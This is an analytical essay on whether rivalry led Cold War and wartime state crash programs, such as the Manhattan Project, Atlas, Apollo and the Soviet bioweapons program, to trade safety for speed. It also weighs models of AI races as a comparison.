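# Safety shortcuts and safety innovations in the Manhattan Project and Cold War state crash programs

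## The programs, their deadlines and how accepted risk is judged

Between 1942 and 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union ran huge, urgent state programs to build nuclear weapons, long-range missiles, spacecraft and, on the Soviet side, biological weapons. Most of the people who ordered them believed that a rival might get there first. Some of the programs killed their own staff, and a few endangered people who didn't know the work existed. They also produced safety inventions, such as coded locks on nuclear weapons. Whether the rivalry made the work more dangerous than necessary matters today because people who worry about a race to build artificial intelligence often cite the atomic bomb as a precedent. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recommends reading that history as the story of a journey "in a nearby land", which can offer useful hints but isn't a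 reliable guide.

A crash program is a state project that has top priority and a deadline, and whose managers treat time as scarcer than money. A project can become one quickly. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 1999), a short official history, dates the change for the American bomb to the spring of 1942, when a lack of funds and deadlines gave way to "a clear goal, plenty of money, but too little time". Managers in that position spend money to save time. They pay for several designs at once because they cannot yet tell which will work, and they start on the factory before the laboratory has finished. Because the American missile program of the 1950s had top national priority, it received funds without first having to show that the weapon would work, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF's Missile Program*. Project Mercury, which put the first Americans in space, initially lacked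 such a rating. As a result, it did not get money for overtime or first call on scarce materials until well into 1959, according to *Brickbat Priority*, a chapter in NASA's history of the project.

### Four programs

The Manhattan Project (1942–45) built the first atomic bombs. Its rival was Nazi Germany, where chemists had discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938. In September 1942 the Army gave command to Leslie Groves, an engineer officer who had overseen construction of the Pentagon. Groves answered to a small Military Policy Committee, which was under a Top Policy Group that included the vice president and the secretary of war. Ord puts American spending on the project up to August 1945 at $1.83 billion, about nine days of the country's war spending, and the peak workforce at a little over 125,000. Gosling puts the total spending at about $2.2 billion. The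 project's effective deadline was the end of the war rather than a set date. In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime science office, told Franklin Roosevelt that bombs might be ready in the first half of 1945. Roosevelt could have stopped the work, but hardly anyone else could, because secrecy freed Groves from ordinary peacetime politics as long as the White House backed him.

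The thermonuclear race followed the first Soviet atomic test, in 1949. A thermonuclear or hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to set off a much larger one in heavy hydrogen. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to pursue one at high priority. The report of the General Advisory Committee (1949) records that no member would endorse the proposal. Six of the eight who attended wanted an unqualified promise never to build the weapon, while Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the United States to invite other nations into a joint pledge. The commission then told President Harry Truman that it could not finally resolve the question itself, according to a memorandum reprinted in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. Truman announced on January 31, 1950 that work would continue,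 and in early March secretly ordered an all-out effort, as an essay in The New York Review of Books recounts. The advisers had thought success within five years somewhat more likely than not. The first large test came in under three, in November 1952, with a yield (explosive energy) of 10 megatons, or ten million tons of TNT. The Soviet Union had begun its own high-priority program at about the same time as the United States, according to York (1975), in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, and tested a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

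Lighter hydrogen bombs made long-range missiles worth having. On May 14, 1954, the US Air Force gave its highest development priority to Atlas, an intercontinental missile, according to *The 6555th*, a history of an Air Force missile unit. The National Park Service says Bernard Schriever, a 43-year-old brigadier general, ran the program from a new office on the West Coast and had six years to deliver a working weapon. The program had two major contractors in 1954. Within a few years it had more, each using thousands of subcontractors and suppliers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Air Force's Ballistic Missile Program*. The president and the National Security Council had granted the priority and could have withdrawn it.

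The race to the Moon grew out of the missile race. Siddiqi (2000), in *Challenge to Apollo*, traces the Soviet space program to engineers who tested old German missiles after the war with Stalin's approval, and who later diverted part of the military work to launch Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. In April 1961 Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Six weeks later John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to a Moon landing before the decade was out, which gave Apollo the plainest public deadline of any of these programs. Apollo, run by the civilian space agency NASA, is usually estimated to have cost about $25 billion and employed around 400,000 people at its peak, most of them at private firms. Congress approved the money every year and could have cut it off. In the Soviet Union several design bureaus, the most important led by Sergei Korolev, competed for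 the support of party leaders, who could also cut off funding but faced no public vote. In early 1967 three American astronauts and one Soviet cosmonaut died within three months of each other.

The Soviet biological weapons program fits the pattern least well. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) dates the program to 1928 and its great expansion to the end of 1971, when the Communist Party's Central Committee approved the expansion. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons the following April, and the program violated the treaty from the time it took force in 1975. A directorate of the General Staff, the armed forces' planning body, supervised the work under General Yefim Smirnov, and much of it took place inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities, which agrees with the "more than forty sites"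 in *Biohazard*, the memoir of Alibek, a former Biopreparat deputy chief. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the fullest Western history, puts the staff at 65,000, according to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly.

The Soviet biological weapons program's rivals were the United States and, in the minds of many of the weapons scientists, China. No fixed deadline is known, though one may be recorded in papers that Russia still keeps secret. The nearest known equivalent is a target for standby plants to be able to start producing thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. It was therefore a crash program more in its priority and funding than in its dates. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, argues that under Leonid Brezhnev the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, left decisions about stopping the program to the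 military. Mikhail Gorbachev certainly knew of the program later. American and British leaders and diplomats pressed the Soviet leadership to close it on as many as fifteen occasions in 1990 and 1991, without success.

### Shortcuts, unrecognized hazards and gambles

Accepted risk is the chance of harm that decision-makers allow in a program, whether they know about it or have not checked for it. Harm can come about in several ways, and who or what deserves the blame depends on which one occurred. People who write about reckless crash programs tend to lump these together. A hypothetical rocket-fuel factory illustrates the differences.

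A safety shortcut means skipping a known protection, usually to save time, save money or keep a secret. For example, a factory's rules may require every new tank to hold pressure for two days before anyone fills it, and a manager fills one after six hours to make a Friday shipment. If the tank instead passes its full test but bursts a month later because the fuel slowly eats the alloy, a reaction no chemist had yet discovered, the factory has met an unrecognized hazard. Nobody skipped a precaution in that case, because none was known. A gamble means knowingly accepting an estimated risk, as when engineers calculate a 1-in-200 chance that a new engine will explode on its stand and report it to the minister, who orders the firing. The gamble may be foolish or sensible, depending on the stakes. The best-known candidate for a gamble in these programs is the question of whether a nuclear explosion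 could ignite the atmosphere, which physicists raised and calculated before the first test.

The categories are not always easy to separate. If a chemist had asked for a month to soak the alloy in fuel and the manager had refused, the burst tank would start to look like the result of a shortcut, although nobody knew what the month would have revealed. The definition of accepted risk mentions not looking because a hurried program can keep people ignorant of a danger just by leaving them no time to investigate.

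Not every skipped step is a safety shortcut. The Manhattan Project left out the pilot plant, the small trial factory that normally comes between laboratory and full production. Gosling calls this a violation of all manufacturing practice, but describes the consequences as shutdowns and endless troubleshooting. Groves was mainly risking delay, and showing that he also risked injury would require separate evidence.

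A case from the autumn of 1942 comes closer to a real gamble with public safety. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago part of the project, had the first experimental reactor built under the grandstand of a sports field in the middle of the city without telling Groves or the project's executive committee of scientists. Fermi's calculations gave reasonable assurance that the chain reaction would not run away. After the others found out, Groves and a group of scientists that included Robert Oppenheimer took several days to satisfy themselves that the danger was small, and the experiment went ahead in December. Compton was the first to accept this known danger, on behalf of a city that had no say. The record doesn't show whether he would have done the same if the project had not been racing Germany.

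### What it takes to blame the rivalry

To blame rivalry for a risk, one must show that the same program would have taken less of that risk without a rival. This is hard to show, and it is not enough to say that without the Soviet Union there might have been no Apollo, and so no Apollo deaths. Siddiqi describes American space policy in the 1950s and 1960s as largely a series of responses to what the Soviets were doing, or to what policymakers thought they were doing. If that is right, rivalry caused every death and every success in American spaceflight in those years, in the sense that the programs might not have existed without it, but this does not show that rivalry made them careless.

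It helps to split the harm into two factors:

expected harm = amount of dangerous work × chance of harm in each piece of work

Suppose a program with no rival would fire ten test rockets, each with a 1 percent chance of a fatal accident. The expected number of fatal accidents is 0.1. If a rival appears and the program fires twenty rockets with the same care, the expected number doubles to 0.2. If the hurry also raises the chance per firing to 2 percent, the expected number doubles again to 0.4. Only the second doubling comes from shortcuts and schedule pressure. The claim that racing makes states careless is about the risk per firing, so it can't be established just by showing that crash programs had many accidents.

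York's article on the hydrogen bomb is a good model of counterfactual reasoning. York supposes that in January 1950 Truman took the advisers' advice while the Soviet Union pressed on. In York's worst plausible version, the Soviet hydrogen bomb arrives in November 1955, as it did in fact, and the United States, prompted by a smaller Soviet test in 1953, has its own between September 1955 and April 1956. In the version York finds most probable, Soviet designers have neither the 1952 American test to spur them nor any clues from its fallout, and they need until 1957 or 1958. York concludes that restraint would almost surely not have endangered the country. The argument depends heavily on a personal judgment of how fast Soviet designers worked, but York makes that dependence visible to critics. York was asking about national security. A historian could study accidents the same way, by supposing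 there had been no rival, leaving the engineers and the physics unchanged, and working out which of the missing precautions would have been kept.

Without a rival, a program would probably lose much of its budget, and a slow, poorly funded program is not obviously safer than a fast, well-funded one. Separating plutonium from used reactor fuel involved extreme radiation. Ord notes that the Manhattan Project handled this by building the world's first remotely operated plant, with early closed-circuit television. A peacetime laboratory might have had years to spare but no money for such a plant. Rivalry could therefore raise or lower the chance of harm, and its effect could differ between hazards within a single program.

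Another difficulty is that people invoke rivals for their own purposes, so a memorandum that cites the enemy is weak evidence that the enemy was its author's reason. Yuri Ovchinnikov, the biochemist who did most to persuade the Soviet leadership to put genetic engineering into weapons, seems to have cared mainly about rescuing Soviet biology and about his own standing. Colleagues attribute to him the remark, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas allows that the line may be apocryphal, but finds former weapons scientists nearly unanimous about Ovchinnikov's influence. Rivalry still mattered, because the argument worked only on officials who feared the United States.

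Some evidence can still help answer the question. The most direct is a record of the decision itself, especially one in which somebody asks for a specific precaution and is told there is no time because of the other side. The General Advisory Committee's report is also valuable because it records what informed people wanted to do instead. The records are lopsided, though. Siddiqi remarks that almost everything written about the Soviet space program before 1988 became obsolete once the archives began to open. The founding papers for biological weapons have never been made public.

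One can also compare rivals. Ord calls the atomic bomb "something of a natural experiment" because five powers attempted it during the Second World War. But if two racing states have the same kind of accident, that doesn't show that the race caused it, because the technology may simply be dangerous. It would be more useful to compare states under different pressure, such as one that believed it was comfortably ahead and one that knew it was behind, but other things would need to be roughly equal, and they seldom are.

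Probably the best evidence comes from watching one program as the pressure on it rises or falls, since the people and machines stay much the same. Several programs went through such changes. American spending on the bomb was more than a hundred times as high in the three years after September 1942 as in the three years before. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test, and Apollo kept flying after it reached the Moon in 1969. Even these comparisons are hard to interpret, because engineers learn, and a program may grow safer with age whatever its rival does. The Soviet biological program is the strangest case, because it expanded enormously while outside pressure seems to have fallen. The United States renounced its own biological weapons in November 1969 and had destroyed its stocks by 1972.

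## Four readings of what rivalry did to safety

The Soviet biological program grew while its main rival was leaving the field, so danger did not always rise and fall with the intensity of the race. Explanations of how rivalry affected safety fall into four groups. Some writers think rivals sacrifice safety for speed. Others think governments protect themselves even in a race, because their own accidents hurt them first. Sociologists tend to focus on the organizations and the machines rather than the rival. A fourth group blames secrecy and the lack of anyone outside a program who could stop it, and sees the rival mostly as an excuse. Most of these writers would accept that the other explanations are partly right, but they disagree about which cause did the most harm and therefore about what would have prevented it.

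### Speed bought with safety

The clearest statement of this view is a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to finish a powerful technology first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had artificial intelligence in mind, but they think the model also suits other races in which the winner gains a large advantage. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take, and every precaution slows it down. The fastest team wins. The fewer precautions the winner took, the more likely its success is to turn into a disaster, which in the model is equally bad for everyone. The model also includes enmity, which is how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

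In this model, a race can become dangerous even if no team is reckless. One team cuts its precautions slightly to get ahead, the others respond, and the cutting continues until no team can gain by changing course alone. Greater enmity between teams increases the danger, as does adding teams under most conditions. A lot also depends on how much speed a team gains by skipping precautions. Teams can be careful and still compete when skill decides the race, but when skill hardly matters, the only stable outcome is that no team takes any precautions.

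Information also increases the danger, a result the paper describes as surprising. The teams are safest when none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. If they can all see each other's abilities, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, which is very little when a rival is close.

Ord describes a wartime episode in which ignorance of a rival's progress pushed scientists toward dangerous work. After the Chicago reactor ran in December 1942, American scientists realized that radioactive material from a reactor could poison an enemy's food. They knew very little about the German program and feared it might have had a working reactor for years. By mid-1943 some of them had begun to work out which isotopes would make the best poison for American use, and how to spread it. They dropped the idea when further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to try it.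 Ord thinks that news of a close rival usually speeds dangerous work, that news of a distant one usually slows it, and that it is hard to say which effect is larger on average. The episode supports the broader claim that fear of a rival leads people into danger. But it doesn't show the effect in the model, which is about people taking less care in each piece of work, because here fear led scientists to consider additional dangerous work.

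Two of the model's assumptions fit the Cold War programs badly. The first is that a precaution always slows a program, when a fire or an explosion can delay it far longer than the missing check would have. The second is that a disaster harms every team equally. Igniting the atmosphere would have done so, but a spacecraft fire leaves the rival free to continue, so a careless team may lose both its crew and the race. If managers kept their slow precautions in place while their estimates of the rival rose and fell, that would be strong evidence against this reading.

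### Self-protection and the value of a lead

American nuclear officials did consider what an accident with their own weapons would do to them. In October 1957 an analyst at the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, which handled nuclear weapons for the military services, tried to work out how likely an accidental explosion could be before the risk became unacceptable. The resulting paper, *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons*, begins with the possible consequences. The explosion might destroy part of the stockpile along with the aircraft or missiles meant to carry it, kill large numbers of soldiers and civilians, and leave vast areas uninhabitable. The public would probably blame the military and the scientists, and political pressure could then cut back the weapons programs. An enemy might attack during the confusion, or Americans might mistake the accident for an attack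 and retaliate.

Nearly everything on that list would harm the United States, and several items would harm the armed forces in particular. Even an officer who cared only about beating the Soviet Union would have had reasons to want safe weapons. Iklé (1958) went on to propose locks and sensors for the weapons themselves in *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

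The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argues in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that states act with more care when they expect a war to be costly. He later applied similar reasoning to accidents, arguing that new nuclear states "have every incentive" to take good care of their weapons because they will not want to invite retaliation for a warhead that went astray. He also argued from history that relations among the nuclear powers were most hostile when their arsenals were new, crude and presumably hard to control, yet all of them kept control. If hostility made states careless, one would expect the worst results in those years.

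The 1957 paper also shows the limits of self-interest as a motive for safety. It used a measure from an earlier Army study, which had converted the major American catastrophes of the previous fifty years into equivalent nuclear yields. The study concluded that, since the country had survived those, it could survive accidental explosions at a similar rate, but it proposed a peacetime limit of roughly a tenth of that rate. The 1957 paper recommended the full rate for weapons in "operational storage", which included bombs on aircraft waiting to strike. A country that wanted to be able to retaliate, the analyst wrote, "must accept some degree of risk". The analyst also doubted that the services would tolerate safety features that made weapons any less reliable.

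The command circulated the paper to stimulate ideas and did not adopt its conclusions, so it is better evidence of how an official could reason than of actual policy. This official took self-protection seriously but allowed ten times the risk for the weapons that mattered most against the rival.

A related argument is that a state far enough ahead can stop to check something and still finish first. *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), applies this to a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Aschenbrenner argues that with a two-month lead the United States would have no margin for safety and would rush on for fear of China, while with a two-year lead it could "cash in" part of the lead, for example by delaying six months at a critical point to get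 better assurances. As a precedent, Aschenbrenner cites the US offer to help other countries with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for rules against the spread of the bomb. That precedent concerns who got the weapons, so it is little evidence of whether the leader built or tested its own weapons more carefully because it was ahead.

People often use the two arguments together, but they conflict on close races. Waltz's reasoning implies that even states in a close race will be careful, while Aschenbrenner agrees with Armstrong and colleagues that a close race is very dangerous. Aschenbrenner also expects a leader to use its spare time for safety rather than for a bigger stockpile or an earlier landing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that can measure the gap does this. Real leaders can misjudge the gap, as the scare over radioactive poison shows, and a lead that nobody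 knows about doesn't make anyone more careful. The strongest evidence against Aschenbrenner's expectation would be a program whose managers knew they were comfortably ahead and still skipped known precautions.

A government acting out of self-protection also has little reason to worry about harm to others, such as islanders downwind of a nuclear test. This reading may therefore not hold for fallout abroad, even if it is right about warheads stored at home.

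### Organizations and their machines

The sociologist Charles Perrow explained accidents without reference to an enemy. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that any organization whose technology is both interactively complex and tightly coupled will eventually have a serious accident. Sagan's *More Will Be Worse*, a chapter on the spread of nuclear weapons, defines an interactively complex system as one with many interrelated but unplanned interactions that people cannot readily understand. In a tightly coupled system, it explains, the steps depend heavily on timing and must happen in a fixed sequence, with little slack. Complexity produces combinations of small failures that nobody foresaw, and tight coupling leaves no time to interrupt them. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, though they may be rare.

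High-reliability theorists, a rival school, study organizations that run hazardous technology and seldom fail. They accept that people aren't perfectly rational. In Scott Sagan's fair summary, quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), they believe that good design and management can make up for human weaknesses. They recommend backup safety devices, learning by trial and error, and a strong culture of discipline. But in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011), Dulac, Marais and Leveson argue that the school's conclusions are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

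Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using formerly classified archives, and sided with Perrow. The book's own contribution is an account of politics within organizations. Some leaders of a hazardous organization may put safety first, while others care more about output, the size of their unit or their careers. These conflicts help explain why organizations build such dangerous systems and why they learn so little from failures. After an accident, leaders have an incentive to blame the operator, which clears them and costs less than changing the procedure. Operators know this, so they don't report the next incident. A strong culture can make things worse if its members care too much about the organization's reputation.

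Backups can also create new dangers. Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, wanted to know whether a dead radar link at Thule in Greenland meant a fault or a Soviet attack. The North American Air Defense Command, a separate organization, had already placed sensors there to detect a nuclear explosion. Strategic Air Command wanted a warning system under its own control, so it also kept a bomber armed with thermonuclear weapons circling overhead to watch the base. Sagan points out that nobody at headquarters had imagined the plane crashing and its bombs going off, which would have seemed to confirm a Soviet attack.

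Diane Vaughan, another sociologist, studied how people come to accept a danger they have seen coming, using the case of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing seven people. Engineers at the company that made the booster rockets had advised against launching below 53°F because cold threatened the boosters' rubber seals. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle took off at 36°F. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan expected to find "amoral, calculating managers" and instead found people following a clear decision procedure. Vaughan told Times Higher Education that actions that had looked like violations were consistent with NASA's own rules.

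Vaughan calls what happened the normalization of deviance, the process by which departures from an organization's safety standards become an ordinary part of its work. Shuttles kept coming back with damaged seals. Each time, engineers studied the damage, made a fix and judged the remaining risk acceptable, and the next review started from that judgment. In the imaginary rocket-fuel factory, this would be like cutting an hour from the two-day pressure test each time a tank held, until the test lasted six hours without anyone having chosen that length. Shortcuts made this way are harder to find in the records, because there may be no day when somebody decided to drop the precaution.

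In 2003, more than eleven years after the Soviet Union dissolved, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of flying shuttles with a different known fault. So organizations can drift into danger without a rival superpower, but this doesn't show that the Moon race was harmless in 1967. Vaughan counts pressure to produce among the causes of the drift, and a rival is one source of that pressure.

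Sagan's account also leaves room for rivalry as a cause. Commanders coupled the nuclear arsenal tightly so that they could retaliate promptly if the Soviet Union attacked. If so, rivalry helped give the system one of Perrow's two dangerous properties. Normal accident theory is also hard to test, because its defenders can attribute a long run without disaster to luck. The best check would be to compare similar organizations that used similar technology under very different pressure from a rival. If their safety records differed sharply, organization and technology couldn't be most of the explanation.

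### Secrecy and the missing outsider

No single writer makes the full case against secrecy, but it can be pieced together from several of the same writers. Ord comes closest when discussing the physicists who asked whether a bomb could ignite the air. They took the question seriously, but wartime secrecy kept outsiders from reviewing the calculation, and their wish to give their country the bomb could have biased their judgment. Ord suggests that the project might have assigned a "red team" to argue against going ahead, or had separate atomic scientists analyze the problem independently. Neither would have required telling Germany anything. On this view, the race explains why the work was kept secret from the enemy, but not why so few people inside the project checked it.

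Secrecy also kept less from the Soviet Union than from the American public. Soviet scientists guessed in 1940 that the Americans were working on a bomb, because well-known physicists had stopped publishing, and the spy Klaus Fuchs later gave Moscow detailed knowledge of how to compress plutonium in a bomb. Most Americans had neither source, and they could not debate the accident standard discussed in the 1957 paper. Hellman, in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, states its basic assumption that accidental nuclear explosions could acceptably kill about as many Americans a year, on average, as hurricanes, tornadoes and earthquakes. The paper became available only after the journalist Eric Schlosser pursued a Freedom of Information request that the Federation of American Scientists' *Acceptable nuclear risks* calls "laborious".

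Some concealment had nothing to do with the Soviet Union. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, officers in Montana rigged their missiles so that they could launch them independently. Sagan recounts that someone then altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from finding out. He emphasizes civilian control of the military for this kind of reason, and outsiders did sometimes step in. In 1968, after a series of bomber crashes, civilians ended the practice of keeping nuclear-armed bombers constantly in the air, although Strategic Air Command went on planning to fly them over Thule in a crisis.

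Secrecy also had benefits. Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of the nuclear chain reaction, persuaded Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite was suitable for reactors. Ord thinks this probably left German scientists dependent on heavy water, a scarce alternative whose main source the Allies could sabotage. Armstrong and colleagues find that, in their model, teams are safest when they know nothing about anybody's progress, though they acknowledge that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements depend on.

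The disagreement is partly about what is being kept secret. Hiding how close a program is to finishing may calm a race, but hiding its failures mostly protects the people responsible. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a full account of a warhead accident may reveal how the warhead works. Spaceflight is the best place to test the case against secrecy. NASA worked largely in public and had to ask Congress for money every year, so if Apollo failed in the same ways as its secret Soviet counterpart, secrecy can't have been the main cause.

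### Where the evidence can decide

The readings make different predictions on five questions that the record can at least partly settle. One is whether the race was real. Believing that a rival is close can tempt people to cut corners even if the belief is wrong, so the lack of a real race doesn't refute the claim that rivals trade safety for speed. It is a problem for anyone whose argument relies on a lead, though, because the program was ahead and didn't know it. Those who blame secrecy would ask who could have corrected the mistake.

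Another is whether anybody checked for catastrophe. Self-interest should lead people to check seriously for any danger that would kill them and their families. If hurry was the problem, we would expect the physicists to have had too little time or strong encouragement to stop at a comforting answer. If secrecy was the problem, the check could have been honest and competent and still have missed an error that an outsider would have caught.

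The deaths in spaceflight are strong evidence that schedule pressure harmed safety only if someone proposed a specific repair and managers refused it to meet a deadline. They are weaker evidence if the crews died of hazards that engineers had stopped noticing. Even where managers did refuse a repair, the historian must ask who set the deadline and why, since officials can impose deadlines for anniversaries and budgets as well as for races.

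How states responded to failures is a harder test of the self-protection reading. A state that fears its own accidents should find the cause and fix it, even if its rival gains a few months. Sagan would expect the operator to be punished and the procedure to stay largely unchanged. If secrecy is to blame, people in one laboratory may learn the lesson thoroughly but never pass it on to the next.

Finally, the evidence from safety devices depends on why they came when they did. Coded locks and better-protected warheads are good evidence that nuclear states see to their own safety only if the people who controlled the weapons wanted these devices. If the services resisted them because they feared a weapon might not work against the Soviet Union, and civilians had to overrule the services, the same devices are evidence that rivalry held safety back and outside authority moved it forward.

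## Whether the rival was really racing

The United States rushed two crash programs to beat rivals that turned out to be far behind. Germany gave up on building an atomic bomb for use in the war before Groves took command of the Manhattan Project. In 1960 American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have dozens or hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the middle of 1961, but then found that it had a couple of dozen at most. Some races were real, including the one for the hydrogen bomb. But when a race was imaginary, the people who took risks to win it gained much less than they thought.

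### Germany's decision in 1942

Germany started early, in September 1939, when its army took over a group of physicists nicknamed the uranium club. According to Kant (2002), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, the project never had many more than 70 to 100 scientists, who worked in scattered institutes. In May 1942 a group in Leipzig showed that an arrangement of uranium and heavy water could multiply neutrons, a step towards a chain reaction, about a month before Fermi's team got the same result with graphite. Kant concludes that German work on reactors, though not on bombs, was then roughly level with British and American work.

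The war in Russia was going badly, and in December 1941 the German authorities ordered an end to research that would not produce results in time for the fighting. After a conference in February 1942, the officers in charge concluded that Germany could not have a bomb during the war, and the army withdrew from the uranium research. In June the physicists met Albert Speer, the armaments minister. According to *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026), Speer came away convinced that a bomb was hopeless and started the V-2 rocket program instead. The uranium research continued on a small scale, mainly to build a reactor.

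Germany spent about 2 billion marks on the V-2 and about 10 million on its wartime nuclear program. It made less than 14 tonnes of uranium metal during the war, while a single American pilot reactor, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, held about 100 tonnes. Popp and colleagues conclude that the German bomb program "was never started", and so did not fail. Kant thinks the scientists must have known that a bomb was the main purpose of the army's program, even if several of them cared more about the reactor. Historians still argue about how hard the Germans tried, but Allied investigators found no trace of even the early stages of bomb development.

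It's less clear whether Germany could have built a bomb if it had tried. Ord considers the threat serious even in hindsight, because Germany had early political support for the work and enough industry. Popp and colleagues think Germany could not have built a uranium bomb. They say it might have made a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had begun a determined project by about mid-1940, but they consider this unlikely. Their estimate is more persuasive because they compare Germany's resources with what the American plants used. If they are right, the danger had largely passed two years before the Manhattan Project got going.

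### What the Allies knew

American and British scientists had good reasons to fear a German bomb. German chemists had discovered fission, Germany was known to have started uranium research first, and it had quickly repaired a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway after Allied attacks, as HistoryNet notes. Ord finds it surprising that the two governments spied so little on the German program, especially since they put so much effort into sabotaging its heavy water.

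German scientific publications offered some evidence that Germany was not racing to build a bomb. German journals published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by people a bomb project could hardly have done without. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, who had left Germany for Britain, surveyed this literature in the early years of the war and saw no sign of a crash program. Soviet scientists reached a similar conclusion because Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist, had found time to publish a book on cosmic rays. Popp and colleagues think the Americans probably never studied the journals systematically. In March 1944 Oppenheimer read a German paper that suggested the Germans were far behind, but he warned a security officer that it might be a deliberate deception.

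British scientists knew by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, according to the Federation of American Scientists (1994). It adds that they don't seem to have tried very hard to tell the Americans, who did not accept what they did hear. That August the Military Policy Committee, to which Groves answered, still feared that in a long war Germany might have a usable bomb first. The United States might then have to "stand the first punishing blows", the committee wrote in a report quoted by Makhijani (1995), in *“Always” the target?*

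The scare over German radioactive poisons came in the same months, and in May 1943 the committee discussed commissioning an American study of such weapons. The scientists feared a working German reactor, but Germany never built one that sustained a chain reaction. An experiment in early 1945 came close. Reliable news that Germany had no working reactor would have removed the main reason to begin the American study.

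Groves sent a unit called the Alsos mission to follow the Allied armies through Europe and look for German nuclear work. In November 1944 it captured scientists and their papers in Strasbourg. This evidence convinced Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*.

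### Work after the rival dropped out

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, left the project that December. He had joined because he feared a German bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 article, he writes that he had already begun to doubt the danger when he saw how long the work was taking the Americans, even with all their resources. He stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut, according to an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009), and asked to leave when he learned that they had given up long before. The head of intelligence at Los Alamos insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving.

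Rotblat's motives may not fully explain his departure. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports biographer Andrew Brown's view that the British also had reasons to push him out. Groves was quarreling with them about foreign scientists, and Rotblat was still a Polish citizen.

Most of Rotblat's colleagues stayed. The reason they most often gave him was curiosity about whether the bomb would work as calculated. Others thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, or worried about their careers. He believed the majority were content to let someone else decide how to use it. Many may not have known that Germany was out of the race. Stan Norris, a historian of Groves's career, writes in a comment on Wellerstein's post that Groves was convinced of this by early December and tried to limit the spread of the news so that the scientists would keep working.

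Work at Los Alamos sped up after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Oppenheimer testified at his 1954 security hearing that the staff had never worked harder to save time than between the German surrender and the use of the bomb. One reason was the war with Japan, which an earlier bomb might end sooner. The Military Policy Committee had discussed a Japanese fleet as the first target as early as May 1943, partly because the Germans would be more likely than the Japanese to learn from a bomb that failed to explode.

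Makhijani also points to the money already spent. James Byrnes, who directed the government's war mobilization office, warned Roosevelt in March 1945 that if the project failed it would face "relentless investigation and criticism". Some officials may already have seen the Soviet Union as a rival. Rotblat remembered Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Wellerstein finds the story plausible but a little too perfect.

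Germany's collapse is a weak test of how rivalry affects safety, because the pressure on the Manhattan Project continued afterward. Any precautions the project skipped in the summer of 1945 are therefore poor evidence about the race with Germany and better evidence of what a crash program does once it has a deadline and a large bill to justify. The Soviet biological weapons program also outlasted the competition that was supposed to explain it.

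### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many American experts believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). They feared that it could use this "missile gap" to blackmail other countries, or to destroy American forces in a surprise attack. The agencies disagreed about the size of the threat. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) list the forecasts they had made the year before for the number of Soviet ICBMs ready on launchers:

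| Source of forecast | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |

On September 21, 1961, the intelligence agencies issued a new joint estimate that credited the Soviet Union with 10 to 25 ICBM launchers. The State Department later published it as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. The CIA's forecast for mid-1961 had been at least six times as high as the new estimate, the Air Force's at least eight times, and the Army and Navy's at least twice.

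People often give a lower figure. Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear strategist at RAND who had worked on the supposed missile gap, later wrote that the 1961 estimate found four Soviet ICBMs, against about forty American ones. The estimate's published conclusions don't support that count, but on either figure the Soviet Union was far from having the lead that Americans had feared.

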